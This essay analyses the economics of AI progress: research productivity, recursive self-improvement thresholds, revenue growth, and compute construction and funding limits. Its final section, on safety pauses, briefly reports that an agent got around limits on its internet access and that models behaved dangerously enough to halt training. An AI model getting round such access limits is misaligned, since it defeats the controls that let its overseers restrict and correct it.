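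This is a serious objection to the economy-wide figures, although changes in patent law can affect how many patents firms file. The objection matters less for AI capability, because a model's benchmark score doesn't depend on whether customers buy the model.

### Which gains count

Research productivity also depends on how we measure progress. Suppose a team of 100 crop scientists raises yields by two bushels an acre every year. That is 4% growth when the yield is 50 bushels and 1% when it is 200. Bloom's measure falls by three quarters, although the team's size and annual gain stay the same. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* comment on the paper asks why proportional growth should be the benchmark.

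Bloom and colleagues chose to measure proportional growth because many economic models assume that a constant number of researchers can sustain it. They acknowledge that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder. If we count transistors added per researcher instead, productivity in chip research rose more than 100,000-fold, because transistor density rose about three million-fold while research effort rose only 18-fold.

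The choice of unit also affects the results for AI. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady rate since April 2024, so if company staff doubles each year, points gained per employee halve each year. But if each five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, as it roughly does for METR's 80% measure, then the hours added to the time horizon per employee have risen. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a unit in which exponentially growing research eventually produces exponential growth. Such a unit makes the Jones formula usable but doesn't show which gains are worth most.

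### Friction in science

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay against the idea that AI could improve itself explosively. He wrote that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools. Yet scientific progress has been roughly linear while the number of scientists and their budgets have grown exponentially. He thought this was because the first people in a field make the easiest discoveries, collaboration gets harder as the field grows, and newcomers need longer training.

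The argument gives good reason to expect β to be above 0, but the table of doubling times shows that progress can still accelerate if better AI adds enough research. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the unit used to measure it, since a discovery has no natural size. Some of the friction applies less to AI systems than to people. For example, a company doesn't have to spend decades educating each copy of a model, because all copies start with the same training. But the loss of the easiest discoveries would affect both people and AI systems.

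Human science is also a limited precedent because it has mostly improved scientists' tools, not their brains. AI research improves the systems that may do the next round of research. The effect of friction therefore depends on how much of the research AI can do.

### How much research AI now does

Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff have moved from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that report, says that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

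*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other measures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have been at most 1% at the start.

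These measures don't show how much faster the research went. An agent can write more lines of code than a person would need for the same job, and a company may use a lot of compute on agents before it knows whether they help. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a 1.4- to 2-fold gain.

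In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher valued coding agents at 40% of their team's headcount. If that means 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is in METR's range.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill explain that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from ordinary feedback to fully automated AI research. In their paper, they instead ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

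The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1: the return to research (*r*), the increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index, and the number of points that better algorithms add.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They put the third number at 6.5, so a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points. The product reaches 1 if each point raises research effort by 15%. In that case a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 1%, and that eventually leads to another 1% gain in efficiency.

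Their estimate of the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a nearly 12-fold speed-up.

The calculation is very rough. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Mythos Preview. The estimate of *r* comes from dividing growth rates, a method that gave nearly three times the careful estimate for chess. The next table repeats the calculation with other speed-ups and with values of *r* from Erdil and colleagues. A result above 1 would mean self-sustaining acceleration.

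| Speed-up over 16 points | *r* = 0.83 (chess) | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.44 (vision) | *r* = 2.42 (top of the range for vision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2-fold | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 4-fold | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.36 |
| 12-fold | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 2.44 |

Only the most optimistic combination of a reported speed-up and *r* exceeds 1. However, these figures average over more than a year, and the effect per point is probably rising. If researchers' speed-up went from twofold to fourfold within the last four and a half points, the feedback would already be at the threshold for *r* = 1. METR independently found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before October 2025. A stronger effect could explain this, but so could greater spending. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

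The choice of index matters less here than for research productivity. If Epoch AI doubled all its scores, each point would raise research effort half as much, but better algorithms would add twice as many points, so the product of the two would stay the same.

### Whether AI labour can offset the decline

AI can make up for falling research productivity without causing self-sustaining acceleration. If *r* is 1, research effort must triple each year for algorithms to keep improving threefold a year. Anthropic's reported fourfold speed-up over about 14 months is equivalent to 3.3-fold a year. If that figure were right and applied to all research work, AI would have supplied the whole increase in effort without any new staff. A twofold speed-up over the same period would be 1.8-fold a year, and hiring and experiments would have had to supply the remaining 1.7-fold.

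This offset also depends on spending. Claude improved over those 14 months partly because Anthropic trained it with more compute. If compute stopped growing, each new model would improve less and add less research labour.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that use the same amount of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one stage to a tenth. The total falls by 45%. Even if that stage needed no compute, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a program can check the result, such as making inference faster, and less with designing new architectures. They therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until it is limited by work that AI doesn't yet do well.

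### Whether experiments are the real limit

Most research ideas in AI have to be tested by training models, so adding researchers, human or artificial, may only mean longer waits for chips. In the chess data, the number of tests predicted progress, although Erdil and colleagues did not compare it with the number of developers.

Economists often estimate the importance of an input by its share of spending, assuming that companies divide their budgets sensibly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour counts for a third of research effort and everything else stays fixed, making labour four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold (4 to the power ⅓). For a 12-fold rise, labour would have to become over 1,700 times as productive.

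OpenAI's survey points in a similar direction. Its median answers suggest that losing 30% of compute hurts a team as much as losing 40% of its staff. The same kind of formula would then give compute about 59% of the weight and labour 41%, and agents would raise a team's total research effort by about 23%, much less than the 1.7-fold gain per person. This inference is rough because it combines the median answers to two separate questions.

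Both calculations assume that a team can always replace some experiments with more thinking, though each extra hour of thinking replaces fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how easily labour can replace experiment compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. If the two can't replace each other at all, extra AI labour adds nothing once the chips are fully in use. But if agents learn to choose better experiments or get more from small ones, compute limits progress much less.

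Training compute may separately limit progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms bring larger gains at larger scale, and Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an algorithm is useless until a developer has enough compute to exploit it. If compute stopped growing in that case, capability would eventually stop growing too, however many researchers were working. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing, and might find others if it didn't.

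A company could settle much of this by giving some teams more AI labour, others more compute and others both, and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, asking managers to estimate how much faster they would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

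## Whether spending can keep growing: revenue, construction times and physical limits

If each step in AI capability requires more spending on chips, experiments and researchers than the last, the steps can keep arriving on schedule only while someone funds the increase and builders and chip makers can meet the demand.

### Altman's case that each step pays for the next

In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman argues for ever-larger investment in AI on the grounds that the value of equal gains in intelligence rises faster than exponentially, and that falling prices lead customers to use much more AI. His one example of falling prices is the drop of about 150-fold in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He illustrates the claim about value only by imagining an agent that can do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up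 to a couple of days, and then a million such agents in every field of knowledge work.

His argument depends on two multiples, one for cost and one for revenue. The table assumes that the first step costs 1 and earns 2, and that each later step costs ten times as much as the one before.

| Step | Cost | Revenue, if it rises 5-fold each time | Revenue, if it rises 10-fold each time | Revenue, if it rises 5-, 10- and then 20-fold |
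|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In the last column, which is Altman's case, the developer only breaks even on the second and third steps but earns twice its cost on the fourth. In the 10-fold column every step earns twice its cost, so investors could rationally keep paying even though value grows no faster than exponentially. In the 5-fold column the third step loses half the money spent on it.

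Value to customers also differs from revenue to the developer. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold in a year, revenue from that level stays constant only if customers use ten times as much of it. Competitors can also force prices down. TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cut the prices of two of its latest models after corporate customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese ones.

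### OpenAI's charts and Ord's reply

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), charts the company's data-centre capacity and annualised revenue, both of which roughly tripled each year. She describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. The table adds Epoch AI's estimates of how many Nvidia H100 chips would match the computing power in those data centres.

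| End of year | Capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Equivalent H100 chips | Revenue per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion | 100,000 | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion | 400,000 | $15,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | $10.5 billion | 1.7 million | $12,000 |

OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt barely changed. If a gigawatt costs about the same to build each year, OpenAI's position resembles the 10-fold column, where revenue grows as fast as cost. Revenue per unit of computing power fell by about 40%, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

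Friar says that OpenAI's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute", and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. Ord replies that revenue may be driving compute instead. If a company spends most of what it earns on chips, its revenue and compute will grow together even if extra chips bring in no extra customers.

Anthropic's record in early 2026 gives some support to both. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, while its compute spending reportedly doubled only in the following quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. That order fits Ord's account. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand and that paying customers hit usage limits and outages, so more compute would probably have brought in more revenue then.

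How long spending can grow depends partly on whether compute creates revenue or revenue comes first. If compute creates revenue, a developer can grow by building ahead of demand, but if revenue comes first, building ahead risks leaving the developer with too few customers. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know the demand, and Axios notes that buying too much erodes their margins and buying too little sends customers to a rival.

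### Revenue compared with capability

Comparing revenue with a measure of capability is a rough check on Altman's claim about value. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the annualised revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic so that one company overtaking the other does not distort the trend.

| Period | Combined revenue at the start | Growth per year | Growth per five-point step |
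|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion | 7.5-fold | 2-fold |

By August the total was $105 billion. The last column assumes three five-point steps a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue grew by a larger factor at each step, as Altman's claim implies. Over the same steps, the cost of a frontier training run grew about 1.5-fold and Anthropic's total compute spending about 1.6-fold.

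This revenue growth is the best evidence that the steps have been paying for themselves, but part of it has little to do with better models. Customers take years to adopt a new technology, and You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. Growth also comes in spurts. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023 after it launched ChatGPT, then tripled in 2024. The 2026 spurt came after capable coding agents appeared around the end of 2025, and it may fade in the same way. Anthropic also counts the full price of tokens sold through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own cut, which inflates the combined growth as Anthropic's share rises.

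Someone who asked Ord about OpenAI's charts raised another difficulty. If an agent's work is worth what a person would charge for it, a two-hour task is worth twice as much as a one-hour task, so doubling the time horizon can't justify more than twice the cost. The questioner considered this too simple. The limit is also weaker than it seems, because one doubling of METR's 80% horizon corresponds to roughly one five-point step, and training cost per step has risen by less than a factor of two. Running costs could still exceed the limit, since they may rise faster than task length.

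### What the companies earn and spend now

Figures for the two leading companies differ greatly in quality. Anthropic had to file accounts with the US securities regulator because it plans to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* summarise the November 2026 update to that filing. OpenAI's recent revenue is known mainly from press reports.

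| Quantity | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Filing |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs, same quarter | About $10 billion | Filing |
| Anthropic's future spending commitments | $895.4 billion | Filing |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press reports |
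| OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 | About $50 billion | Testimony by its president about plans |
| Largest cloud companies' capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | $156.1 billion | Epoch AI's measure |
| Same companies, 2027 | Over $1 trillion | Forecast |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The press figure of $65 billion for Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of July can be checked against the filing, where third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year.

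Anthropic's revenue now covers much more of its spending than it did a year ago. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, it had about $4.5 billion in revenue and spent $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on compute for research, and investors supplied the rest. Its compute and infrastructure costs fell from about 160% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to about 57% in the same months of 2026.

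Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing about 2.4-fold in the second. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, compared with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The net loss for the first nine months of the year was about $104 billion, but Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* attributes a substantial part of it to changes in the accounting value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The net loss is therefore a poor measure of the cost of AI.

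Anthropic also has spending commitments of $895.4 billion that run until 2045, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* argues that the company needs annual revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Anthropic can easily pay if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but it could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation. One quarter of slower growth isn't enough to show which is happening, particularly as growth of even 47% a quarter would increase revenue more than fourfold in a year.

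### How long it takes to build more compute

Investment adds compute only after a delay. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how this delay, from planning a project to using it, grows with the amount invested.

| Main obstacle | Investment by one lab | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
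| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From top to bottom, investment rises 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, or about one year on average for each tenfold increase in investment. But going from a $3 billion data centre to the $30 billion scale adds about a year at most, while going from $30 billion to $300 billion adds two to three, because existing chip factories can no longer meet the demand.

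Epoch AI expects investors to respond to uncertainty about returns by increasing spending in stages. They might invest ten times as much as before, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to do so again. Increasing spending a thousandfold at once would be faster but would waste an enormous sum if the returns disappointed. Longer lead times delay the evidence about earnings, and so slow the next round of investment.

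OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made this estimate, and the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI puts the date at around 2035.

The five-year difference depends on how far projects overlap. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or less than two tenfold steps. If companies started each project before finishing the last, an extra year of lead time per tenfold step would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI gets a longer delay because it assumes that delays accumulate from one step to the next, which makes sense if investors wait for results. It also acknowledges that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold step, and that companies could shorten them by applying for permits before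 they have the funding.

### What companies have built since

xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had over 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days. The usual time for a project of that size is one to two years. A company that is willing to pay and to take risks can evidently beat the table, at least once, but one site doesn't show that others can do the same at ten times the size. Meta's Hyperion, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

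Developers also build large sites in stages, so the first buildings can start providing compute well before the whole project is complete. They sometimes delay the later buildings until they have learned from the earlier ones, which reduces the time saved.

Building at several sites at once saves more time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centres being built for Anthropic, with 168 to 430 megawatts for computing equipment at each and 1.43 gigawatts in total. A company that builds this way can add a gigawatt in about the time it takes to build a few hundred megawatts at one site. This works well for serving customers and running experiments, but a single training run would have to be split across sites, which requires the more complicated methods that Google and OpenAI have used.

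The table's first row is also out of date. It lists renting as an option only for projects below $30 million, but by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic avoided the construction time because xAI had already done the building. Such deals move compute between labs without adding to the world's total, so they can't shorten lead times for the industry as a whole.

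Anthropic has traded capital for time by paying more to get compute sooner. Asianet Newsable reports that the company obtained $5 billion of compute in the third quarter through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts and were a primary cause of its operating loss. If that compute had been about 11% cheaper, the loss would have disappeared.

The leading labs' spending shows no sign so far of the predicted slowdown. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the company plans to triple its compute spending in 2026. But the data centres that opened in 2026 were mostly planned when the sums were smaller, and the longest delay in the table applies at $300 billion, which no lab has yet reached. OpenAI forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will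 have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold in the two years before.

### Power and memory

To get the large power connection a data centre needs, developers need permits, finished work on the grid connection and electrical equipment as well as land. This is why Anthropic's deals draw on several developers who already control suitable sites. When the grid can't supply enough power, a developer has to add power plants. The largest American plants, of 100 to 1,000 megawatts, have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI uses a figure of two to three years, assuming that AI companies will pay to remove some of the usual obstacles.

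Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. HBM is stacked memory that feeds the processor data quickly, and advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. Memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

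If packaging and memory stop being the limit, the next limit is the factories that make processors. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips. AI companies could therefore grow by taking capacity from phones and computers, but they can do that only once. Another commenter expected factory capacity to become a limit around 2028. New equipment for an existing factory takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and TSMC's factory in Arizona was expected to take about three years to build, not including permits.

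The supply of computing power was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled from the second quarter to the third. Chip sales raised the world's computing capacity 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold because newer chips handle that work better. Demand has grown faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that demand grows roughly 10-fold a year and the number of tokens the world could serve grows 3- to 4-fold, though it says direct comparison is difficult.

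### Whether the funding will hold

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of funding is unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American compute. Lenders have since provided or promised nearly all of that sum, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in early 2026.

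The lenders lent to companies created for the purpose, which buy the chips or build the data centres and lease them to Anthropic or its partner Fluidstack. The lease payments repay the loans, and the equipment serves as collateral. Broadcom and Google, which benefit when more of their chips are in use, promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop.

The interest rates on the chip debt suggest how risky lenders think this is. They charged 5.75% on $24 billion that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On $24 billion, that 2.75-point gap comes to $660 million a year. Part of the gap exists because borrowers must repay the backed debt first, so Broadcom's promise alone is worth less than that. Lenders were willing to take the risk on Anthropic directly, but only for a small part of the total and at a higher rate.

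The Information takes the opposite view, calling capital the main bottleneck in an article that introduces a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. It combines an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion with a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030, and gets a total approaching $7 trillion. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence for easy funding comes from a smaller scale. The $7 trillion is about 140 times the sum that lenders have found for Anthropic.

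The companies that have paid for most of the build-out are also running short of spare cash. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep increasing their spending. The suppliers' loan guarantees also concentrate the risk, because if demand for AI disappointed, Anthropic's payments, the resale value of the chips and the suppliers' own sales could all fall together.

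### When the growth would have to slow

*Slowdown After 2028* bases its forecast on the price of a single frontier training system. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion in 2024. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips, would cost $22–28 billion in 2026, which implies that the price rises 2.35-fold a year. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the post, the 2028 system is borderline plausible, but the 2030 system probably can't happen unless AI first becomes a transformative commercial success.

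Revenue has grown enough since 2025 to make a $140 billion system look easier to fund. If the system lasts five years, the length of Anthropic's chip leases, it costs about $28 billion a year before electricity and interest. OpenAI plans to spend more than that on compute in 2026. A $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year over the same lifetime, about one and a half times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August, so it would depend on several more years of rapid revenue growth.

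Commenters disputed the post's estimate that, on a flat budget, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth in compute from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years. One based the calculation on physical production instead. If the area of chips produced grows 1.3-fold a year and performance per unit area grows 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold a year, and the same increase takes about 17 years. Chip makers might also cut their profit margins, but the post's author calculated that even removing all avoidable margins would save less than three years.

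The post adds that training text will run out at about the same time as money. Many recent models activate only a small part of the network for each token, which saves compute but requires more training text. The author estimates that the best training run on a $140 billion system could use 1,400 trillion tokens, compared with about 240 trillion in the unfiltered Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but that probably won't close the gap, so they may have to use the extra compute for video or reinforcement learning.

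Epoch AI reaches a similar date from the world's supply of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and their compute is growing faster than the total. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, a combined share of 20% becomes 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in about five. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry.

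If compute growth slowed from fourfold to threefold a year, each step would take only a little longer. In the worked example for the time-per-step formula, a step would take about 2.1 years instead of 1.85 if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, and about 2.3 years if their progress slowed in proportion. Keeping the whole industry's compute growing fourfold a year would be much harder. Epoch AI calculates that AI capital spending would have to more than double every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling alone would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Without that speed-up, it still doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because chips would keep improving and even flat spending would add to the stock of compute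 for years.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

In the model that Whitfill and colleagues applied to OpenAI's spending projection, a slowdown in compute delays harder milestones more than easier ones. If the horizon doubles every four months until the start of 2028 and every eight months afterwards, it reaches a task length three doublings beyond its early-2028 level a year late, and one six doublings beyond that level two years late. The slowdown also delays milestones at 80% success more than those at 50%, because the 80% horizon reaches any given length later and so has more doublings left when growth slows.

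The delays also grow if capability responds less and less to extra compute. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, using the slight flattening in their Llama and Qwen data, the delay for tasks that take a week rose from two years to seven. They consider their main forecast a lower bound if returns do diminish. The forecast is therefore more sensitive to this flattening, which they estimated from two model families, than to most of the assumptions about spending.

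In their model, hiring would offset little of the slowdown. They calculate that if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while the growth rate of compute halved, the growth rate of the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. They fitted the model to data from 2018 to 2025, before the recent faster doublings, so the dates it predicts are probably too late.

### Time lost to safety pauses

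Developers also lost time in 2026 because their models behaved dangerously. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

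A five-point step on the Epoch Capabilities Index now takes four months, and a two-week pause is about an eighth of that. Neither the time-per-step formula nor the lead-time table includes such delays, and more money doesn't necessarily shorten them. If each new generation of models takes longer to make safe, steps will take longer even when developers have enough chips and funding. The record is too short to show whether safety work is taking longer with each generation, and OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.
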